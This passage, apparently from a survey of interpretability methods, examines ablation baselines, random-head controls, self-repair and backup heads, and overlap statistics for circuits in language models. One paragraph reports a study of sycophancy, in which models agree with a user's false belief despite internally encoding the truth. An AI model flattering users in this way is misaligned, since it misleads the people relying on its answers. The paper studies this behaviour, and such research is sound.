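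The choice of ablation method also affects how well a circuit scores. Li and Janson compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand with circuits found by an automatic search. When they ablated everything outside the circuit with means, resampled values or the benchmark values, the search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss. With optimal constants, the best circuit of equal size had only 29% less. They conclude that under the older methods, spoofing by the parts outside the hand-found circuit had raised its loss. That is plausible, but with constants tuned for so many ablated parts at once, some may actively help the circuit.

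Optimal ablation can understate necessity. Every prompt in the Mary and John task calls for a name, so the constant that replaces a head's output can still signal "output a name". A head whose only job was to send that signal would then look unnecessary. Li and Janson also concede that some spoofing may remain, because every available value might convey some information to the later layers.

### One circuit, many scores

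The circuit found by hand kept 87% of the full model's margin in its original keep-only test. Miller and colleagues rescored it with other reasonable methods and got some scores above 100% and others below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit's margin in favor of the right name is larger than the full model's, and a score below 0% means that the circuit ranks the wrong name higher.

Ablating with resampled values gave lower scores than ablating with means, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions that the circuit left out. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores. Miller and colleagues were most concerned about the version that kept specific connections at specific positions, because it best represents the original hypothesis. Its median score was well over 100%.

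A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing its margins by the full model's. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the full model's gives 89%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

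Knowing a model's algorithm does not settle which ablation method is right. Miller and colleagues tested this with tiny transformers compiled from code. In one, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x, a connection gives an attention head only one useful piece of information, each token's position. The connection looks unnecessary under resampling, because positions are the same in every prompt, but necessary under zeroing, which erases them. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and given lower scores to search algorithms that used resampling. When Miller and colleagues scored each algorithm against the circuit that matched its ablation method, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

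They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In their view, someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zero ablation, and someone who takes that decision for granted should use mean ablation. This works well for compiled models. In a trained model, though, zeros also cause spoofing, so when zeroing a component hurts performance, the component may supply something constant that the task needs, or the zeros themselves may be causing the harm.

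Later studies, also of silent computation, have run into the same problem:

- Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested circuits for copying a sequence in five Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, instead of only the connections that the search had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The paper also warns that the choice between zeros, means and resampled values may change which circuit a search finds.
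- *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used single-head ablations to look for backup heads in GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the rankings scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means.
- *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found zero ablation harsher than mean ablation and its keep-only scores more variable. In one Llama model, a comparison set of heads often beat the proposed circuit in the keep-only test, yet knocking that set out did much less harm. Zeroing the other heads may have helped by removing interference.
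- Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, avoided zeros and used activations from corrupted prompts of the same form, because zeroing confuses "this edge mattered" with "this input is unfamiliar".

### How much harm do random heads do?

A better replacement value reduces spoofing but doesn't show how much ablating arbitrary parts would damage the model. To measure that, the experimenter needs a matched control, which applies the same ablation to randomly chosen parts.

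In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 32 arithmetic word problems. They saved each head's output at every token while the model wrote a chain of thought. They then copied these outputs one at a time into a run without a chain of thought, just after the words "The answer is", and measured how far each moved the prediction towards that of the chain-of-thought run. For each part of speech in the written solution, such as nouns or numbers, they chose the three heads with the strongest effect, then zeroed those heads while the model wrote its chain of thought.

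| Heads set to zero | Accuracy | Problems right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 65.63% | 21 |
| random heads, equal in number | 37.50% | 12 |
| heads chosen by their response to random activations | 12.50% | 4 |
| heads chosen by their response to chain-of-thought activations | 0% | 0 |

When random heads are zeroed as a control, the model loses 9 problems. Without that control, all 21 lost problems would count as evidence about the chosen heads. The difference of 12 is still large, and by a sign test on the paired problems, the probability of getting a result this lopsided by chance is about 0.0005.

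The third row is harder to dismiss. Dura and colleagues found those heads by injecting random numbers, so nothing connects them to chain-of-thought reasoning in particular. The researchers suggest this procedure picks out heads sensitive to any disturbance. The heads chosen with real activations did worse by only 4 problems, and the same sign test gives a probability of 0.125, which is weak evidence. With a second way of ranking heads, the two scores were 2 and 9 problems.

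The random heads matched the chosen ones in number but not in layer. Between 70% and 76% of the heads chosen with real activations were in the middle layers and very few were in the early ones, so their location could explain part of the difference. Dura and colleagues also ablated heads only by zeroing them. Written reasoning is especially easy to disrupt, because the model reads its own output and one garbled token can spoil every later step.

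The types of error suggest the same thing. Some ablated runs lost the phrase "The answer is", mixed in material from the worked example in the prompt, or corrupted numbers. A model that has trouble keeping track of text can make these errors whether or not it can still reason. Zeroing the chosen heads also reduced the number of bare sums solved correctly from 11 to 3, while zeroing random heads left it at 11. So the heads seem to matter for arithmetic, but their effect isn't specific to written reasoning. Dura and colleagues accept this and describe the heads as supporting several overlapping functions.

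Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on silent reasoning. The model had to answer True or False immediately after prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". They sorted attention heads into three roles. Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses, transmission heads gather information within a clause, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the stated truth values. They then mean-ablated the top heads in each role and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads.

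In the two Qwen3 models, ablating heads from any of the three roles lowered accuracy well below the level with random heads ablated. In Mistral-7B, accuracy fell sharply whether the ablated heads came from a role or were random, and the researchers call this model "globally sensitive". In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating eight heads from any role lowered accuracy to about the same floor, so the test couldn't separate the roles. A paper that tested only Mistral and had no random condition could have reported strong evidence of necessity for almost any set of heads. The experiments used mean ablation, so avoiding zero ablation would not have prevented this mistake.

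The control in this study was lenient. Chen, Yan and colleagues shortlisted heads by how much ablating each one reduced support for the right answer, then drew the random heads from outside the shortlist. Ablating the random heads had therefore already looked less harmful, which makes the gap in Qwen3 easier to obtain and the damage in Mistral more striking. The comparison among the three roles avoids this problem because the heads for all three came from the shortlist. In Qwen3, fact-retrieval heads generally mattered at least as much as transmission heads, and splitting heads mattered least.

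A control ablation should match the number of components ablated, as well as their layer and type, which can also matter. Even with a control, the replacement value needs checking. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures necessity by replacing activations with zeros, but repeats its main tests with means because zero is an arbitrary value to the model.

### The zebra finch that got its song back

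Ablating random heads shows how fragile the model is in general, but an ablation can also damage a specific later component that relies on steady input. Neuroscientists have seen this in animals, where they can compare a sudden loss with a lasting one.

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a zebra finch brain region that sends input to HVC, which is essential for song. They injected Nif with a drug that silences neurons. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into the variable, unstructured sounds made by young birds and by adults that have lost HVC. By the usual test, this result would make Nif necessary for song.

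Other birds had permanently lost Nif on both sides. When they began singing again two days after surgery, their songs were much the same as before. They hadn't sung in the meantime, so they couldn't have relearned the song by practising.

To see what happened during the gap, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped immediately and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs after the damage were badly degraded, but by the second day the song had reliably recovered, and HVC's activity during singing had returned to its old pattern. Silencing Nif had deprived HVC of its usual excitation, which disrupted a function that HVC could perform without information from Nif. Injecting the drug above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect on song, so leakage into HVC didn't explain the disruption. The team found a similar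 contrast in rats that had learned to press a lever twice with a precise delay. Silencing motor cortex ruined the skill, but rats with permanent damage there could still perform it.

Hu and colleagues use the finches as a warning for interpretability research, since the effect of an intervention depends on both the part and the system's response to losing it. The parallel is useful but imperfect. A model's weights don't change while it runs, so an ablated model never gets the two days that the birds had. (Later layers can compensate at once to some extent, which is called self-repair.)

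Retraining is the closest equivalent to recovery. Senthil Kumar removed connections in rounds, and after each round trained a small add-on to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining connections. The same search without training ended with circuits 7.4 times as large on average. Training therefore made it possible to remove many connections that the frozen model needed. Unlike the birds, the model received training, which may have created a new route instead of restoring an old one.

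Recovery doesn't prove that a part was uninvolved, either. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons within HVC itself. Song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then returned very similar to the original, although some of HVC's activity stayed abnormal. In Reardon (2015), *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, says that the brain works on several timescales, so any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

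### What a well-controlled ablation supports

A harmful ablation is most informative when it breaks one ability and leaves a closely related one intact. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports such a case in silent reasoning. After seeing sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, a model continued the pattern on new sums. Ablating a selected group of attention heads reduced the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised ordinary correct answers to 100%. The result was the same whether the ablation replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, averages from ordinary sums, or values specific to each prompt.

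General damage can't explain this, because a broken model would not have started adding correctly. The choice of replacement value is also an unlikely explanation, since three different values gave the same result. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this group of heads is necessary in the interventional sense: on these prompts, with the weights fixed and the rest of the model running, the model needs their contribution to add the extra 1.

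The sequential-patching study could support a similar claim about written reasoning if ablating the chosen heads still did far more harm than ablating random heads from the same layers, using mean or optimal ablation. With the chosen heads ablated, the model would also need to be able to write ordinary text and solve bare sums as before.

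## Why can reasoning survive the loss of a part that was doing the work?

Replacement values can make a part look more important than it is, but ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. An experimenter may remove a head that was clearly raising the score of the right answer and find that the model still gives that answer. Researchers have mostly studied this with one-token answers, where the model writes no intermediate steps that could make up for the loss, so the explanation has to lie in its other activations.

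Reasoning could survive the loss of a part for any of three reasons. The part may have been irrelevant. It may have been redundant, meaning that other parts were already supplying enough to produce the answer and kept doing so after the loss. Or other parts may have changed their output in response to the loss, which is called self-repair. The final answer is the same in all three cases, so an experimenter has to look inside the model to tell them apart.

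| Explanation | The part's contribution in the intact run | Other parts after the loss | Effect of holding the other parts at their intact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| irrelevant | none | no change | none |
| redundant | some | no change | none |
| self-repair | some | support the answer more, or oppose it less | more damage |

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their circuit for the Mary and John task. Three "name-mover" heads in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" from the last position and raise its score. The researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages, expecting the behaviour to break, but the margin of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. When they searched the damaged model again, they found other heads that now affected the output directly, and they called the eight strongest backup name-movers.

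In the intact model, four of these backup heads already behaved much like name-movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two favoured "John".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name-movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' own contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name-movers but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model, the margin fell by a further 0.57. This is self-repair by the test in the last column of the table. There was also some redundancy, because the backups were already contributing before the removal.

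Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused this self-repair. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still encourage it.

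### Direct and total effects

McGrath and colleagues compared two ways of measuring a layer's importance. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the answer's score when every later part recomputes. The direct effect is the change when every other part keeps its value from the intact run, so that only the ablated layer's contribution to the final residual stream disappears.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. We would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute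 more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

Late MLP blocks also responded to the ablation. They tended to lower the leading answer's score in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP blocks.

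Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements from whole layers to individual heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{score}$ is the change in the right token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score. Ablating it removes that 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the loss. If the score had fallen by 0.5, self-repair would be zero. If it had fallen by 0.8, the result would be −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage, because later parts have started to work less well.

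Researchers ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other models. For many heads in later layers, the parts of the model after the head partly made up for its loss. The amount they restored varied between heads and, even for one head, varied widely from token to token. It ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction. An average repair of 70% can therefore include many prompts on which very little was repaired.

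This way of measuring repair can misclassify the loss of an intermediate reasoning step as breakage. A head that writes "Peru" into the middle of the Lima computation may add nothing directly to the score of "sol", but it matters because later parts turn the country into its currency. Its direct effect is near zero and its total effect may be large, so the equation would class its removal as breakage. McGrath and colleagues found large total effects and almost no direct effects in early layers. Measured self-repair mostly concerns the last stage of producing an answer, and Rushing and Nanda say it is unclear how far their mechanisms apply to anything else.

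### Where the repair comes from

Some of it comes from arithmetic that no head or neuron performs. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head with no later components to respond to it, Rushing and Nanda derive

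$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token's score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablating the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21, because the 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this as a rough indication. The effect also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of the tested tokens when the head's output was replaced with resampled values, and on all of them when it was replaced with zeros.

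A second source is erasure. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds to that head by subtracting 0.7. If we remove the head, the subtraction disappears too, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though nothing has replaced the head. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the single most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different prompts tended to involve different neurons, which is one reason repair is so irregular.

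The third source is other heads that contribute more, like the backups in GPT-2. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the three sources on the Mary and John task:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the contribution removed and $H$ is the harm that reaches the output. $R$ is the reduction in suppression from heads that normally suppress the leading name, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 of repair, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and MLP blocks.

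Repair was weaker in larger models. After losing a contribution of 0.5 to the margin, Pythia-410M recovered all of it and ended slightly above its original margin, while Pythia-12B's margin still fell by about 0.38. One reason is that the small model's suppression heads were subtracting about 1.1 from the margin before the loss, compared with 0.2 in the large model, so they could offset more of the loss by subtracting less.

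Gupta and colleagues also held the responding heads at their intact outputs, using a slightly larger ablation:

| Model | Contribution removed | Harm, all parts free to respond | Harm, backup heads held | Harm, backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the small model, nearly all of the damage appears only when the suppression heads are also kept from responding. In the large model, holding the backup heads fixed adds 0.30 to the harm, even though the net change across all the responding heads was only 0.07. Some heads were therefore reducing the harm, but other changes may have offset their effect, so the net response can be small even when individual heads do respond.

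None of this explains why a model should respond this way when nobody ablates its heads in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that can cope. Rushing and Nanda prefer the idea that many layers do the same kind of work in turn, each correcting whatever error is left in the current guess. If an early head doesn't move the name, the residual stream still reflects that the name needs moving, and a later head moves it instead. They support this by reporting that GPT-2's backup heads start moving names when given the residual stream that the name-movers normally read. But they also report that some basic kinds of head don't seem to be repaired, which is evidence against the idea.

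### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backup responses are already active in the intact model, and that ablation only reveals them. If they are right, the term "backup" is misleading, because it suggests a part that waits for a failure.

They asked four models whether short factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core, they set it to a series of doses. A dose of 1 is its ordinary value, −1 is its value on the opposite version of the statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict at each dose $\lambda$, and fitted a straight line:

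$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The contributions of 68 of the 81 directions changed roughly in proportion to the dose, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. A part that switched on after a failure would instead stay flat and then jump. For 52 of the 68, the slope $\gamma$ was negative, so they contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights and conclude that self-repair is the release of a counterweight. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task also changed roughly in proportion to the dose, and all seven were counterweights.

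The experiments are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on these tasks, but they don't show that every backup only withdraws its opposition. A direction with own = 0 and $\gamma$ = −1 contributes −1 in the intact model and 0 once the core's signal is gone. This is a release, because the direction only withdraws its opposition. A direction with own = 1.5 and the same slope goes from 0.5 to 1.5, which most people would call a backup. Both count as counterweights, but the documented backup heads in GPT-2, whose direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, look more like the second.

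The same ablation can deliver different doses on different prompts. The earlier head outputs 7 for Lima and 3 for Tokyo, so each city is 2 away from the midpoint of 5. Writing a zero, which is 5 below the midpoint, is a dose of −2.5 on the Lima prompt and +2.5 on the Tokyo prompt. This reverses the head's signal for Lima and strengthens it for Tokyo. Later parts would respond in opposite directions, and averaging over the two prompts could make the response look like noise.

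### Many heads, each too small to matter alone

An answer can also survive because the work is spread across several parts of the model. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text. They showed the models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry *usually* is. They identified a group of heads that helped the model answer "red", then zeroed them together and one at a time.

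In Qwen-VL 7B, zeroing the group of 21 heads changed the answer on 68% of the pictures, and 85.5% of those changes required zeroing more than one head. In PaliGemma 3B, zeroing a group of eight heads changed the answer on 96% of the pictures, but only 35.3% of those changes required zeroing more than one. Zeroing a single head in PaliGemma changed the answer on 59% of the pictures, while the most any single head changed in Qwen was 9%.

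Someone who tested heads only one at a time would find a crucial head in PaliGemma and could easily conclude that Qwen had none. General damage is unlikely to explain the group results, because zeroing the same heads changed at most 2.4% of these two models' answers to questions about the colour in the picture.

Lietzow and colleagues describe the surviving answers as "compensated", but they didn't measure whether the remaining heads changed their output. Removing a single head still lowered the margin of the remembered colour by 0.2 to 1.7. We would expect this if each head added a modest amount to a large margin. The task is also closer to recalling a fact than to multi-step reasoning.

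### Removing the substitutes as well

Ablating one part at a time can miss both inputs of an OR gate, and Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe the same problem for redundant heads in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Joint ablation can address this by removing a part together with its possible substitutes. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name-mover heads and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

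Neuroscientists have used the same reasoning. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Activity in a region of motor cortex on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. Each side might have maintained the plan by itself, the two might have stored it redundantly, or each might have depended on the other.

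When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to its earlier pattern once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either side could therefore maintain the plan, and the connection between them allowed the intact side to restore the disturbed one. Silencing only one side would have shown that the plan could survive, but not what had preserved it. However, the mouse's silenced neurons became active again, while an ablated head stays ablated for the rest of the forward pass, so the equivalent of recovery in a model has to come from other parts.

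Joint ablation takes a lot of compute when we don't know which parts to combine. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. There are about 9 million billion ways to choose eleven heads, the number of name-movers and backups combined. Larger models have many more heads, and searching over neurons would involve even more combinations.

Testing parts one at a time in the intact model can't reliably narrow the search for backups. Suppose a backup contributes nothing while the main head's output is above 1.5, and makes up the difference when it falls below. If the main head's output is 2 on every prompt, the backup's output is zero, small changes don't affect that output, and ablating the backup has no effect. An irrelevant head would give the same results. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves more generally that these tests can fail to distinguish a backup from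 an irrelevant part.

The method in that paper avoids testing most of the combinations by starting from a known set of parts. It measures how much each candidate matters in the intact model, removes the known set, and measures each candidate again. A head whose importance grows is a likely backup. For the 141 heads other than the name-movers, this takes 284 evaluations. Ranking heads this way scored 0.94 at picking out the documented backups, where 0.5 is chance. Among the compared attribution methods that used only the intact model, the best scored 0.67. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depended on removing the name-movers in particular.

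The shortcut requires knowing the main parts already, and removing them may not expose a backup's own backup. The results were also much weaker outside the documented case. Across twelve tests with other sets of heads and other prompts, the ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### What a null result can support

Suppose an experimenter ablates the "Peru" activation and the model still answers "sol". This is evidence against necessity only in the interventional sense, where the other parts are free to respond to the ablation. The model may still have used the activation in the intact run. Similarly, Kadem and Zheng recount that Michel and colleagues (2019) removed each of the 144 heads in BERT, an older transformer, one at a time and found that most mattered little, but this doesn't mean the model could have lost all of those heads together.

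Rushing and Nanda offer some reassurance to people searching for circuits. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, and repair is usually incomplete, so an important part will often still stand out even when repair hides some of its effect. A search is more likely to miss borderline parts and parts whose loss the model repairs completely on a narrow set of prompts.

The experimenter can learn more by reporting the margin on each prompt as well as the answer. Recording the later parts shows whether any of them responded to the ablation, and holding the ones that did at their intact values shows whether the response mattered. But we would learn little about "Peru" from holding *every* later part at its intact value, because those values already include whatever the model computed from "Peru". To find out whether the model had a second route, the experimenter would have to find where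 the model stores any direct association between Lima and the sol, then ablate that association together with "Peru".

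## What does overlap between active units show?

An ablation can show whether an answer depends on a particular activation. Researchers also want to know whether two answers depend on the same activations. For instance, a model may name Lima's currency immediately or only after writing out the steps, and researchers want to know whether it uses the same features both times. They usually select the most active or most important units (attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons or features) in each run and count how many appear in both sets.

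The count of shared units can't show that the model needs them, because nobody has removed them. It can also be hard to tell whether a count is high, since factors that have little to do with reasoning may make two sets overlap.

### How much overlap is more than chance?

The Jaccard index divides the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

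The Jaccard index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Suppose a model has 1,000 units, and we choose the top 100 for each of two tasks. If the sets share 40 units, 160 units appear in at least one set, so the index is 40/160, or 0.25.

To judge that figure, we need a null model, which estimates the overlap we would see if the two tasks were unrelated. Random sets of sizes $a$ and $b$ from $N$ units share $ab/N$ units on average. Here the average is 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10, which gives an index of 10/190, or about 0.05. Around 95% of random pairs of sets would share between 5 and 15 units, so 40 looks like far more than chance.

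But this null model assumes that every unit is equally likely to be among the top 100. Suppose the 1,000 units form ten layers of 100, and both tasks' top units all lie in the last two layers, perhaps because the scoring method gives higher scores to units near the output. Two random sets of 100 drawn from those 200 units would share 50 on average. The 40 shared units are then fewer than expected by chance, so the null model has to draw the same number of units from each layer as the real sets contain.

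*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studies sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, and uses a layer-matched null model for attention heads. Pandey ranked the heads once by how much their output at the end of the prompt differed between users with right and wrong opinions, and again by how much it differed between true and false statements. The paper calls the second comparison "lying", although the model only reads the statements. Both rankings concern silent computation.

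In Gemma-2-2B, the two lists of top 15 heads had 13 in common, where chance predicts about one. Across twelve models, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads. Some overlap could arise just because both lists favor the same layers, so the study also shuffled the top heads within each layer, keeping the number per layer fixed. The real overlap remained highly significant in all eight models given this test.

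Even a layer-matched null model may be too weak a baseline, because some heads are active in almost any task. Pandey found 4 to 7 times the chance overlap even for sentiment and topic tasks, which don't involve judging truth. For prompts that instruct the model to lie, the overlap with sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B was 6 heads out of 15, or 5.5 times chance, which is within the range for the unrelated tasks.

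### When most of the overlap is MLP blocks

The null model should also match the type of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows why by comparing circuits for six tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, the completion task with Mary and John, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. The models answer each prompt immediately, so these results concern silent computation.

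Noising every unit separately would take too many runs, so the researchers estimated the effects with attribution patching:

$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

The first factor is how much an activation differs between the two prompts. The second is how sensitive the right answer's log-probability, $L$, is to a small change in that activation. The main method averages this sensitivity over five points between the prompts. For each of 1,000 examples, the researchers kept the top 10% of units. A task's circuit consists of the units kept in at least half of the examples.

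Chance explains almost all of the overlap between Gemma-2-2B's addition circuit and its circuits for other tasks, once we match components by type. The model has 234 components: 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. The addition circuit has 24 components and shares about 20 of them with the average circuit for another task. Random sets of those sizes from all 234 components would share only two or three, but this comparison ignores type. The addition circuit's 24 components are all MLP blocks, and the other circuits contain about 21 MLP blocks on average. Random sets of 24 and 21 from the 26 MLP blocks would share between 19 and 20.

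That isn't true of every model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains every MLP block, so it necessarily shares any MLP blocks that another circuit contains. On average, it also shares about 8 attention heads with another circuit, compared with about 2 if the heads were chosen at random.

Neurons show the opposite pattern. Gemma-2-2B's addition circuit contains about 850 neurons and shares an average of 25 with each of the other circuits, for a Jaccard index below 0.01. Random sets of the same sizes would share only about 9. Differences in circuit size also limit the index. The circuit for the question about colours has nearly 6,900 neurons, so even if it contained every addition neuron, the index would be only 0.12.

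### Do the same units recur, and does the task need them?

Overlap can also tell us whether a model uses the same units on different examples of one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this with

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

where $C_i$ is the set of top units for example $i$ and $S$ is the task's circuit. If an example has 50 top units and 40 are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 80%. The median across models and tasks was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons.

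Neuron reuse is low but above chance. If each example's top 10% of neurons were chosen at random, practically no neuron would be selected in half of 1,000 examples, so reuse would be zero. The neurons that do recur are a small part of what the scoring method selects on any one example.

A model can show high reuse on a task it does poorly. In Gemma-2-2B, component reuse was at least 91% on every task, including the logic task, where the model answered only 51% of true-or-false questions correctly. In OLMo-2-1B, a stricter form of reuse was highest very early in training and then declined, even though the model was still near chance on most of the tasks.

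To find out whether the task needs the recurring units, the researchers set them to zero and compared the damage with that from a control set:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{control ablated}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{circuit ablated}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}}}$$

If a model scores 90% intact, 80% after the control ablation and 30% after the circuit ablation, necessity is (80 − 30)/90, or 0.56. Average necessity was also 0.56 for component circuits, and it was 0.49 for neuron circuits.

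The researchers describe the control as random units from outside the circuit, matched in number and type, but don't mention matching by layer. Such a control is possible for neurons, because a model has hundreds of thousands of them, but not for these component circuits. In all five models and on all six tasks, the circuit contains more than half of the model's MLP blocks, so too few remain outside it to match. Gemma-2-2B's addition circuit leaves only two. Zeroing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin most tasks, and a control made up largely of attention heads doesn't account for that.

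With a second scoring method, component reuse was still high at 78.4%, but average necessity fell to 0.11. Average necessity for neuron circuits was about the same with either method, so I would put more weight on the neuron results.

### Using another task's units as the control

Units that matter for a different task are a stricter comparison than random units, most of which may do little on any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines a specificity gap as the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

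The gap was 0.7 percentage points for components. For example, ablating the circuit for science questions hurt addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit did. We should expect this when both ablations remove most of the MLP blocks, so the small gap doesn't show that addition and science questions use the same algorithm. Neurons had a gap of 29.4 points, so neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, even though most of an example's top neurons don't recur on other examples.

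The paper uses this to question an interpretation by Merullo and colleagues (2024), who found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads and took the sharing as evidence of a common algorithm. The model may instead need those heads for almost everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which suggests that it does something general.

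Of these six tasks, only the easy and hard science questions are closely related, and they were the only pair whose neuron circuits overlapped much. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested a larger set of related tasks. They divided 46 tasks into four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) according to the brain network that probably supports each task in people. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The models again answered without writing out any steps.

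Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Random sets of the same size would have a Jaccard index of only 0.05%. The top neurons were concentrated in the middle and late layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance, but only to about 0.2% even if they all came from a quarter of the layers. So the domains are less separate than the 3.0% overlap makes them appear.

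The researchers then ablated each task's neurons by replacing their activations with values from an altered version of the problem, and measured accuracy on every other task.

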